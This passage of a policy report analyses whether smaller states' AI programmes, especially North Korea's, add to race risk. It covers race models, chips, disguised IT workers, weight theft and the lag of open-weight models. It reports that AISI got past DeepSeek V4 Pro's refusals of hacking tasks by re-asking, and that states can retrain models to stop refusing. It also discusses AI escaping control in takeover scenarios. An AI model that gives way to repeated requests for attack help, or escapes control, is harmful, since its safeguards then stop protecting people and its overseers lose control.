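Here *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With *m* = 5, a state that is 0.2 behind wins 27 percent of the time, and a state 0.6 behind wins 5 percent of the time. As *m* grows, the better performer's chance of winning approaches certainty, as in the 2013 model. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small lead then does more to raise a state's chance of winning. Public information is safer than private information unless the race is very decisive, because states that learn they are far apart compete less.

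Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser contribute to the risk of disaster. The larger the loser's share of that risk, the more dangerous the race becomes, because safety becomes a public good, with each state giving up speed for precautions that partly protect the other. This result matters more for smaller states than anything in the original model, because it means a country with no hope of winning can still raise the risk, provided its AI is capable of causing a disaster.

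A competitor can also do harm by seeming stronger than it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the first atomic bomb, which the United States built partly out of fear that Germany was close to having one. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. A leader reacts to its estimate of a rival's strength, so a weak but secretive programme could cause more racing than a stronger one that everyone can inspect.

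The weaker state's hostility also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the weaker state is only moderately hostile, or is far behind, it does not use the technology unless it catches up. If it is very hostile and close behind, it will cut corners to gamble for an advantage. This fits China better than any smaller state, since the friendly smaller states have little reason to gamble and the hostile ones are mostly too far behind.

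### Models built for today's AI companies

Recent work by economists is mostly about companies, but it also finds that extra competitors usually add risk. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a period in which AI increasingly automates AI research. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. It keeps the full reward for arriving early but bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe with three labs, a figure taken from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The chance is 53 percent with two labs and 81 percent with four or five, but only the differences between these figures are results of the model. The fifth lab adds no risk because four labs already spend all the compute they can on research.

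Gan gives every lab the same compute, so a third lab is the equal of the other two, whereas a Korean contest team would be much weaker than the leaders. The baseline model also divides a fixed total hazard among the labs. When Gan instead gives each lab its own fixed hazard, labs may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in every case as the number of labs goes from one to five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, get a similar result in a different way. They divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms and find that a more divided industry spends more of the pool on speed and less on safety. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though success has a negative expected value. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so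 it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the stronger conclusion that, in races with one big prize, a harm that falls equally on every player deters none of them because it drops out of their calculations.

But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a newcomer can lower the risk. A public project that puts safety ahead of speed may lead private firms to be more careful, and UChicago Harris reports that Switzerland is advancing a similar model. This is the best formal argument for a smaller state's programme. It presumably holds only if the project has a real chance of winning, because otherwise the leaders could ignore it. South Korea's contest would not count as such a project in any case, since it has no separate score for safety.

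### Whether a newcomer can spoil a pause

Two recent models suggest that a pause could work without the consent of a country that is still behind, contrary to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that risk comes only from pushing the most advanced technology further, so a rival just behind the leader adds no direct danger. If firms see at once when a competitor stops, none of them continues past a certain limit, and this holds for any number of firms. If detection is slow, racing forever can become an equilibrium, and if trust is also low, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

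Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a strategy in which the leader pauses while the follower keeps racing. The leader resumes when either safety research or the follower has caught up. By that logic, the United States and China could pause without South Korea and lose nothing until Korean models came close to theirs. Hidden work is a bigger problem, because the longer a firm can conceal what it has built, the larger the lead it can gain before anyone responds, and the harder it is to sustain a pause. If it had enough compute to approach the frontier, a secret project in a small country could therefore do more damage than an open one in a larger country.

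This reasoning fails if models well behind the frontier are dangerous. A follower that kept racing would then create its own hazards, as the losing state does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

### If smaller states cannot compete at all

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, by Amadori and colleagues, assumes that smaller states are not in the race. It describes a world with no international coordination against dangerous AI, a situation the same group hopes to prevent with a treaty. They argue that once AI does most AI research, the best AI also improves fastest, so the leader's advantage keeps growing. Eventually the leader could overpower everyone else, which they call a decisive strategic advantage. They expect the superpowers to race for it with heavy state support until one of them wins, humans lose control of the AI, or a superpower that is falling behind attacks and starts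 a major war.

In this model, middle powers have little chance of competing with the superpowers and can't force them to stop. Amadori and colleagues think many would ally with one superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy they call the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the patron has to finish first, keep control of its AI and avoid a ruinous war. If the chances of meeting these conditions were, say, 50, 80 and 80 percent, the wager would have a 32 percent chance of success. Even if it succeeded, the middle power would have no protection if its patron later turned on it.

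On this view a national programme adds almost no risk, but an alliance might. In the earlier example with public capabilities, the leader was at 0.9, the rival at 0.7, and the risk was 60 percent. Suppose an ally's money and chips add 0.1 to a team's capability. Giving them to the leader widens the gap and lowers the risk to 40 percent, while giving them to the rival raises it to 80 percent. A weak third team changed nothing in that example, so a country could affect the race much more by choosing a side than by entering. This arithmetic leaves out a danger in Amadori and colleagues' model, where a rival that sees the gap widening may attack while it still can.

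All of this depends on the premise that access to AI overwhelmingly determines what happens between states. So far, middle powers have not behaved as if that were true. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) finds that South Korea, Singapore and India delay, hedge and align selectively. Chatham House argues for national strategies in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) and calls the United Arab Emirates "a valued partner, not a vassal state". In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) argues that middle powers can gain influence by combining complementary strengths.

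Amadori and colleagues could reply that these countries are bargaining before AI has automated its own development, and that their premise is mainly about what happens afterwards. Whether leads are starting to grow is more telling evidence. The OECD finds that developers typically stay at the frontier for only a few months, whereas a compounding lead would keep them there longer. This pattern could change quickly once AI does most of the research.

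Even a growing lead may not give a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that such an advantage requires someone to remain in control of the leading AI, and that faster, less cautious development makes this less likely. A rival might also steal the model. The war in Amadori and colleagues' third outcome is possible only if a state with worse AI can still do enormous damage, so military power must still matter until very late in the race. Several smaller states have nuclear weapons, which even the winner would have to take into account unless advanced AI can neutralise them.

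## North Korea's own AI programme under sanctions

North Korea publishes almost nothing about its AI programme that outsiders can check, so they have to rely on state media, scientific papers, an annual exhibition and statements by intelligence agencies. Such secrecy can itself add to race pressure.

### What outsiders can see

North Korean state media show the leadership's priorities more clearly than what it has achieved. *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략* (윤훈희, 2025), a study of the country's digital strategy, reports that in March 2025 Kim Jong Un named drones and AI as the top priorities in defence research. Planned science spending rose 9.5 percent in 2024 and 9.0 percent in 2025, while the total budget rose 3.4 and 3.8 percent. But the government publishes only growth rates, and the science budget also covers space research, so these figures do not show how much money goes to AI.

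윤 uses a yearly IT exhibition in Pyongyang to gauge progress. The first shows, from 2016, featured video-conferencing and antivirus software. Recognition programs and computer vision appeared in 2019, and an AI programming contest became a regular event from 2022. This evidence is limited because the state chooses the exhibits and foreign experts can't test them.

Scientific papers are more reliable, since reviewers abroad have read some of them. For *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), 38 North, a research project at the Stimson Center in Washington, searched a database of peer-reviewed work for about 800 AI terms. It found 161 North Korean papers from 2017 to 2023, which put the country 145th in the world, near Togo. The count could be too low, because it omits North Korea's domestic journals and any secret work, or too high, because it includes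 papers that use general statistical methods and may have little to do with AI.

Intelligence agencies may know about the secret work, but they rarely publish their evidence. NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* reports that in 2024 an official of South Korea's National Intelligence Service said North Korean hackers were using generative AI to find targets, and that there were signs of an effort to build a domestic model. South Korean agencies also have an interest in the public taking the threat seriously. Press reports can introduce errors too. crypto.news' *North Korea weaponizes banned GPU to steal more crypto* names a graphics card that Nvidia never sold, the RTX 2700, presumably in place of the RTX 2070.

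### The institutes and their foreign partners

North Korean AI research began in the 1990s, and an early product was Eunbyul, a 1998 program that plays the board game Go. 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* describes the institutions that followed. In 2013 the government founded an Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which now belongs to the Ministry of Information Industry. Kim Il Sung University opened a centre for speech recognition, translation and data analysis in 2014, and many universities have added AI courses since 2018.

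Much of the published work is on civilian problems such as predicting droughts and monitoring turbines. However, a 2022 paper on wargaming uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a reward. The reward depended on winning the battle, the share of shells that hit the enemy, and how long the program's side survived. 38 North infers that the simulation was meant for small artillery battles and describes it as embryonic.

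Research Center 227, which is more secretive, belongs to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the military intelligence agency behind much of North Korea's hacking. Daily NK, a Seoul news site with anonymous sources inside the North, reported in March 2025 that the bureau was setting up the centre to develop AI-assisted hacking. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* places such units near the universities that train hackers, and suggests that they combine skills acquired abroad with research at home. Public evidence for the centre is thin, and its size and results are unknown.

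China is the main foreign partner. About 70 of the 161 papers had Chinese co-authors, and the rest of the network covered at least eleven other countries, including the United States and South Korea. The UN Security Council banned scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea in November 2016, but not every paper published after that broke the ban. 38 North describes a 2017 paper on controlling electric motors, with Chinese and American co-authors, that may have come from a project finished before the ban.

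Russia has also committed to cooperate with North Korea in science and technology, including AI, under a treaty that Vladimir Putin and Kim signed in June 2024. In October 2026 the two countries' education chiefs agreed to expand exchanges in AI, as Sokolin (2026) reports in *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI*. Russian engineers have trained large language models and could teach North Koreans a good deal. Russia is less likely to supply chips, because Western export controls have left it short of them too.

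### The Fountain of Wisdom

In November 2026 North Korean television showed what appears to be the country's first AI chatbot, the Fountain of Wisdom. Kim Il Sung University and a Pyongyang software company built the chatbot, which translates and answers questions about science and technology in Korean or English. An on-screen notice tells users not to ask about politics or society, and a filter seems to check each question before the model receives it.

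North Korean state media call the Fountain of Wisdom chatbot "our style generative AI model" (Morales, *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot*, 2026). 38 North thinks the developers more likely adapted a foreign open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, according to Dunya News (*North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition*, 2026). This is an inference, since nobody outside the country has tested the chatbot and its makers have not disclosed the hardware.

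The inference is plausible because adapting a model takes far less computing power than training one. Training a large model from scratch typically takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, while adapting a published one to a new language takes a few old ones, according to Kim Min-jung of the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a South Korean state think tank, in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea unveils AI chatbot, but puts ideological control before innovation* (2026). A downloaded model also runs without an internet connection.

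North Korean researchers can build small models themselves. In June 2026, a team at the State Academy of Sciences described a smaller version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, that they had trained on Korean text for a handwriting recognition system. This shows they understand the basic design of a language model but is poor evidence that they could train a modern one.

### Could North Korea train a frontier model?

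Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, is a useful yardstick, though the leading models of late 2026 probably took more. With Nvidia's B200 chips at 40 percent of their peak speed, the same training would need:

*5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 5.6 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 154 million chip-hours*

Finishing in 180 days would take about 36,000 chips. Each draws roughly 2 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, so the data centre would need about 72 megawatts. Renting the chips at $4.50 an hour would cost about $700 million. Buying them with their servers, at an assumed $50,000 per chip, would cost $1.8 billion.

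| Resource | Needed for the run | North Korea's supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 36,000 B200s | Old Nvidia cards, and an unknown number of newer ones |
| Electricity | 72 megawatts for six months | About 2,900 megawatts on average |
| Money | $0.7 billion to rent, $1.8 billion to buy | About $2 billion stolen in cryptocurrency in 2025 |

Limited electricity would make a long training run harder but probably not impossible. The South Korean government estimates that the North generates about 25 terawatt-hours a year, and the data centre would use 2.5 percent of that output while running. The grid is unreliable and hydropower output falls in the dry season, so power cuts would interrupt the training. But the state could give the data centre priority for power, as it does with weapons factories.

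North Korea could also afford an AI project, but only just. The figure for stolen cryptocurrency comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of governments that tracks North Korea's sanctions violations. *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, cites the figure and adds that North Korea spends cryptocurrency on fuel and military equipment. An AI project would have to compete with those purchases for funding.

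Access to chips is the first limit on North Korea's AI programme. INSS found that the country uses Nvidia's Tesla P100 and GeForce RTX 2070 and a Qualcomm phone processor, the Snapdragon 820, and that it obtains restricted graphics cards through illicit networks in countries such as China. The P100 dates from 2016, and one B200 does the work of about 106 of them. Matching the B200s would take 3.8 million P100s, and the cards alone would draw 1.1 gigawatts, about two-fifths of the country's average supply, so relying on old chips makes electricity a barrier too.

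North Korea may have better chips than these. Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* (2026) reports that state agencies have been ordering high-end graphics processors, some costing tens of thousands of dollars each. The report relies on one anonymous source and gives no quantities. North Korea could plausibly smuggle in a hundred Nvidia H100s. Running for six months, they could perform about 6 × 10²³ operations, twice what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020 but one eight-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. Training Grok 4 in the same time would take the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, which is between 5 and 28 percent of all the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China through 2025.

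If North Korea rented chips abroad, it would not need to bring them across its border. 38 North warns that cloud computing could undermine sanctions that focus on physical goods. A North Korean front company could probably rent a few dozen chips to adapt a model, but few suppliers could provide 36,000 chips for half a year, and those suppliers would look closely at such a large customer.

North Korea also lacks data, because most of its people use a closed domestic network. It probably has no engineers who have managed a training run on thousands of chips. It does have talented programmers. Students from its two leading universities took the top four places in an American company's online coding contest in 2023, according to NK Insider. Even so, a frontier model is well out of its reach. South Korea, which can buy chips legally, plans to use 10,000 for its own frontier project.

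### Disguised workers in foreign companies

North Korea can also acquire AI expertise by getting its people hired at companies that have it. Thousands of North Korean programmers apply for remote jobs under stolen or invented identities. An accomplice in the employer's country often receives the company laptop and keeps it online, so that a worker in China or Russia appears to be logging in from that country. Christina Chapman ran such an operation from her home in Arizona. It brought in $17 million from more than 300 companies, and a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in 2025.

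AI makes the deception easier. 38 North describes workers who copy live subtitles from a job interview into a language model and read out its answers. They also use AI to write their CVs, change their voices and remove background noise. Fake video became more common from the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic found in August 2025 that people who could not write basic code or professional English were passing technical interviews and keeping the jobs, a finding that Korea Daily's *Not just nukes* repeats. The number of workers North Korea can place therefore depends less on how many trained programmers it has.

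The scheme seems to be growing fast, though the measurements are rough. The security company CrowdStrike counted more than 320 cases in the year to mid-2025, over three times as many as in the year before. In September 2026 Fortune reported a claim by the start-up Endorsed that half of all applications for remote IT jobs showed North Korean fraud patterns. This does not mean that half the people hired are North Korean, because a suspicious pattern is not proof and one worker can send hundreds of applications. UN investigators estimated in 2024 that the scheme earned between $250 million and $600 million a year.

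Most of the workers are there to earn money, but some have permission to steal their employers' intellectual property, and some seek out AI companies. 38 North describes a worker who used a language model during an interview with an AI organisation and, on the same day, drew interest from about 20 other companies for jobs in AI development. The account comes from one investigator's unpublished notes.

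An ordinary engineer at an AI company could learn how it prepares data and which training methods have worked or failed. This knowledge may be more useful to North Korea than a copied file, because a worker can memorise it and it remains useful for later models. It would not supply the missing chips, and would help most with adapting open models and running them efficiently, which North Korea can already do on a small scale. A worker could also steal passwords or install malicious software for hackers to use later, which may be the larger danger to a frontier developer.

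### Stealing a model's weights

If North Korea stole a frontier model's weights, it would not need to train its own model. There seems to be no public case of it doing so, but its hackers are capable enough to make this a serious possibility. ISW notes that a North Korean group took $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025, and the theft from Binance in 2026 may have been larger. China and Russia also have the skill to steal weights, although neither has an obvious reason to share them with North Korea.

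Model weights can be easier to protect than money, because a frontier developer can keep them on a small number of servers and limit how much data leaves those servers. But their theft is harder to detect, because the developer still has its model after somebody copies it, whereas an exchange soon notices missing money.

Developers rarely publish the size of their best models. Suppose one has two trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. The file would be two terabytes, which would fit on a single hard drive and take about four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. Holding the weights in memory would take about twelve B200 GPUs, or sixteen with some room for working memory. Sixteen would fit in two servers, cost about $800,000 and draw roughly 32 kilowatts. Holding the weights on P100s would take 125 cards, and the model would run very slowly.

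Export controls therefore do far more to keep North Korea from training a model than from using a stolen one, which would take about 2,000 times fewer chips. The chip shortage would still limit how many copies North Korea could run. Two servers might support a team of hackers or a laboratory, but not tens of thousands of AI agents working at once. North Korea could also run the model on machines in another country.

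Stealing a closed model would put North Korea only a few months ahead, because the best open-weight models are about four months behind the closed ones. The gain would be longer if the developer had withheld the model for safety reasons, and the theft would defeat that precaution. North Korea would not need much of an AI programme to use a stolen model, but it would need engineers to get it running. The team behind the Fountain of Wisdom could probably do this.

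### Who monitors the sanctions

The UN still bans selling electronics to North Korea, but it no longer has a team investigating violations. A Panel of Experts had done so since 2009. In March 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, and the panel closed at the end of April.

Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team that October to replace it. Its members can share intelligence and publish without Russian or Chinese consent. Its October 2025 report covered North Korean hacking and IT workers in detail. But the team has no UN mandate, so other governments have no duty to answer its questions and can dismiss its findings as those of North Korea's adversaries.

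It is hard to tell how much enforcement has suffered. A human rights group cited by ISW counted 1,929 North Korean vessels at the country's ports in 2023, 3,079 in 2024 and 3,756 in 2025. The veto came during this rise, but North Korea had reopened its borders in 2023 after the pandemic, which would have increased shipping anyway.

The old panel would also have struggled to track AI chips. It depended on governments for information, and China often denied violations. A few hundred advanced chips fit in a van, and Daily NK reports that smugglers bring them across the border from the Chinese provinces of Liaoning and Jilin. The new team's members have little access to those provinces. Two servers for a stolen model would fit in an ordinary office, but a data centre with 36,000 chips would be much harder to hide because satellites could see the building, the cooling equipment and the power lines.

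## Published Chinese models and capability without a national programme

Chinese companies publish models that are only a few months behind the best ones, so a state can get a strong model without stealing a frontier one. It needs some servers and a few engineers to run the model, but it does not have to train the model itself or get anyone's permission.

### From R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had previewed o1, the first well-known reasoning model, four months earlier and kept its weights private. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Its 671 billion parameters fit in the memory of one server with eight good chips.

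A ministry only had to copy R1's files and load them onto such a server, where the model ran without any connection to DeepSeek. The ministry's engineers could then train it further on their own documents, or train it to stop refusing requests, and DeepSeek could not see what they did with it.

R1 caused more alarm than its usefulness justified. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think two of its successors, GLM 5.3 from Z.ai and Kimi K3 from Moonshot, can do many of the programming and office tasks that made Anthropic rich.

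Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. Moonshot published the model's weights, so other organisations could run it on their own machines. An improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed in October, and Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and three below Claude Opus 5.5.

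K3.1 Pro is much larger than R1. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls it a "3T-class" model, which implies about three trillion parameters. Under the assumptions used earlier for a stolen model, it would need two or three servers costing $0.8 million to $1.2 million. South Korea's three remaining contest teams have far more chips than that, but none has yet produced a model this good.

It is unclear how many governments use such models. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, says Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the platform Hugging Face over a year. It presents the models as a benefit to less developed nations. But most downloads probably have nothing to do with governments, and Chinese state media have an interest in showing that the world wants Chinese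 AI.

### How far behind a download is

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model 93 days behind the best closed ones on December 3, 2026. Raschka measures the lag by taking an open model's score on an index designed to compare models over time and finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. The best open model, K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. The lag has grown by a day every day since, because no better open model has come out. By the same method, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it was published, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

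Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag is an average over every day from January to late May 2026. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. An open model counts as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. If Epoch AI instead requires the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag rises to six months.

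Open models are further behind in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, a model from June 2026, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. Open models had trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months, using the newer GLM-5.3.

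The American government's testing centre, CAISI, found a longer lag of eight months behind the US frontier when it ran a broad set of tests on DeepSeek V4, a model from April 2026 (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

These lags depend heavily on which tests are used. Developers can train their models to do well on public tests more easily than on private ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds that open models trail by four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suggests that open models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well to unfamiliar problems. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with these models, but the private test results are consistent with his claim. Companies also keep some of their best models to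 themselves, so the true frontier is ahead of the public one.

In other ways, AISI's tests understate what a government could do with the open models. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them, whereas a government could spend months adapting one to a single purpose. The models' safeguards would not slow a government much. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

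A state with a few servers can also run far fewer copies of a model than an American company can, so it has less power even if its model scores equally well. For large cyberattacks or automated research, that difference may matter more than three months of progress.

The lag is longer for models that run on a single desktop computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier from a year or less earlier. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index in February 2026, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed in April 2025. A compressed copy of a model that size takes up about 18 gigabytes and fits on an expensive gaming card, though compression might lower the score slightly. The lag was therefore at least ten months.

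### Why old capabilities get cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the falling cost of AI with two conversions. Money buys computing operations, and operations buy performance:

*performance = fₐ(fₕ(investment))*

Here *fₕ* is the number of operations a dollar buys, which rises as chips improve, and *fₐ* is the performance a developer gets from those operations, which rises as training methods improve. Training a program to recognise images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

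Pilz and colleagues describe two consequences. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance takes less money each year, so more actors can do it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys more performance each year. The largest investors also benefit, so they usually reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and others reach the same level later.

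To illustrate both effects, suppose that a good model costs $100 million to train today. Epoch AI's rough estimate of the compute behind GPT-5, an American model from August 2025, would cost about $92 million at the rental price used earlier for North Korea. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance by a factor of 3.2 a year, and finds that training improves at a similar rate. Together, these trends cut the cost of the same performance by a factor of about 4.8 each year.

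The leaders are also using more compute. Epoch AI finds that the amount used to train frontier models grows fivefold each year, so with the better methods a leader's effective compute grows 16-fold. The last two columns show effective compute as a multiple of what $100 million buys today.

| Years from now | Cost of matching today's model | Effective compute from a fixed $100 million | Leader's effective compute |
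| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $100 million | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | $21 million | 4.8 | 16 |
| 2 | $4.4 million | 23 | 256 |
| 3 | $0.9 million | 108 | 4,096 |

After three years, almost any government could afford to match today's model. But if a government spent $100 million on each new model during that time, the leader's advantage over it in effective compute would still grow about 38-fold.

The rate is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about 20-fold for the coming year. Combined with cheaper chips, that would cut the $100 million to about $3.4 million in one year rather than two to three. Progress may also be slower for outsiders than for the leaders. Pilz and colleagues point out that frontier companies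 increasingly keep their best methods secret, so these spread mainly when employees change jobs or others make the same discovery.

A state that downloads a model pays nothing for training, so the cost of running the model matters more. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the cost of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year. Better methods accounted for about a threefold fall a year, and cheaper hardware and stronger competition for the rest. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 to $2,000 two years later. The price of running the newest models rose over the same period because they were larger and did more reasoning for each answer. K3.1 Pro needs more hardware than R1 did for the same reasons.

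### Distillation

Distillation is one cheap way to catch up. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and saves its answers, often including the reasoning. The developer then removes the bad answers and trains another model, the student, to reproduce the rest. This avoids much of the expensive trial and error that went into the teacher.

When DeepSeek released R1, it used this method to train six smaller open models, made by Alibaba and Meta, on about 800,000 examples produced largely with R1. It published the resulting models, the smallest of which could run on a laptop. A government could do the same with K3.1 Pro, using questions about its own laws, language or weapons.

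Distillation shortens the lag because a follower can start copying a skill as soon as the leader sells access to it. It is hard to tell by how much. A version of R1 from May 2025 scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older, and took roughly an eighth of the compute to train. Some of that saving may have come from distillation and some from DeepSeek's own inventions.

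In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 was far behind the newest closed models at hacking, especially at turning software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this to an accusation by the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that Moonshot had distilled an Anthropic model. The connection is plausible because American companies block many requests for help with attacks, so a model trained on their models' answers would have had few good examples to learn from. But Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking ability. It says it removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

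If the leaders stopped releasing new models, followers that depended on distillation would soon have nothing new to distil. They would catch up with the last public model and then have to do their own research, so they would be less able to undermine a pause than you would expect from their test scores.

### Using the lag to prepare

Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that restricting which models companies may release, as some policymakers plan to do in response to the spread of AI, cannot prevent misuse for long. A rule about frontier models has to cover only the few developers with the most compute, but a rule about a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, has to cover more people every year as that capability gets cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have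 to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land.

Toner would treat the lag as an "adaptation buffer". When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, governments know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can use the time to prepare. They could help power and water companies improve their security against hacking, and guard against engineered diseases by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling masks and developing vaccines that work on whole families of viruses. She supports keeping new models private for a while because it gives defenders more time. She accepts that the buffer may be too short if progress is very fast, and she does not apply the argument to AI that escapes human control.

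The buffer in hacking already looks short. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 could study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous capabilities, says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. Open models also help defenders, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach. This matters particularly for smaller states, whose defenders may have no access to the best American models and so be unable to use the buffer as Toner hopes.

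Defence is harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very good model might not find a cure for a biological agent that a somewhat weaker model had helped to design. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine needs testing, manufacturing and distribution. The first Covid-19 vaccines were approved about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and most of the world waited longer for doses.

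One such buffer, for models that help novices make known pathogens, may already have ended. Toner thought it had begun because OpenAI said in early 2025 that its Deep Research system, which used a version of o3, was close to giving novices meaningful help. About a year later, in January 2026, the open model Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored o3 on Epoch AI's index. A general index is weak evidence about biology, but open models may also have looser safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models.

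There may be no warning before small developers can build some dangerous biological tools. Pilz and colleagues note that an early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train. One B200 chip could do that in a day and a half. If a specialised tool that needed so little compute turned out to be dangerous, there would be no period in which only large companies could build it.

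This does not defeat Toner's argument, because some of the defences on her list, such as masks and cleaner indoor air, work against almost any disease. DNA screening could also stop some attacks before they start. But governments need to build these defences before a model shows the dangerous ability, because a buffer of three to ten months will probably be too short.

### What a national programme adds

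Nearly any state can download K3.1 Pro, so the extra risk from a national programme depends on what the programme adds to that model. It rarely adds better general capability, because few smaller states could train a model as good.

A national programme does give a state more independence. Without one, the state depends on whether Moonshot publishes its next model and what the company leaves out. A government that wanted an offensive hacking model might find the published version weak at hacking. It could try to retrain the model, but would need data and expertise that the download does not include.

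A state that downloads a published model can already use it with some secrecy. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that powerful models on local hardware have ended any hope of detecting misuse for weapons of mass destruction. But rivals can download the same model and test it, so they know roughly what it can do. They can't test a model that a state has trained in secret, so a national programme can add to race pressure in a way that a download does not.

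Specialised data may add more danger than a new general model would. A weapons laboratory has records of failed experiments, and a hacking unit has years of notes on the networks it has broken into. Neither is on the public internet, so no published model has been trained on them. A state can train a downloaded model on this material with a small team and a few servers, which would be much harder for outsiders to notice than a national training run.

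A national programme's most lasting benefit is the skilled people it trains. Engineers learn a good deal from adapting open models, but not how to manage a training run on thousands of chips. If Moonshot published no models after K3.1 Pro, South Korea's teams could keep building better ones, but a state that had only downloaded Moonshot's models would have nothing newer.

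## The 2026 Binance theft and AI-assisted hacking by North Korea

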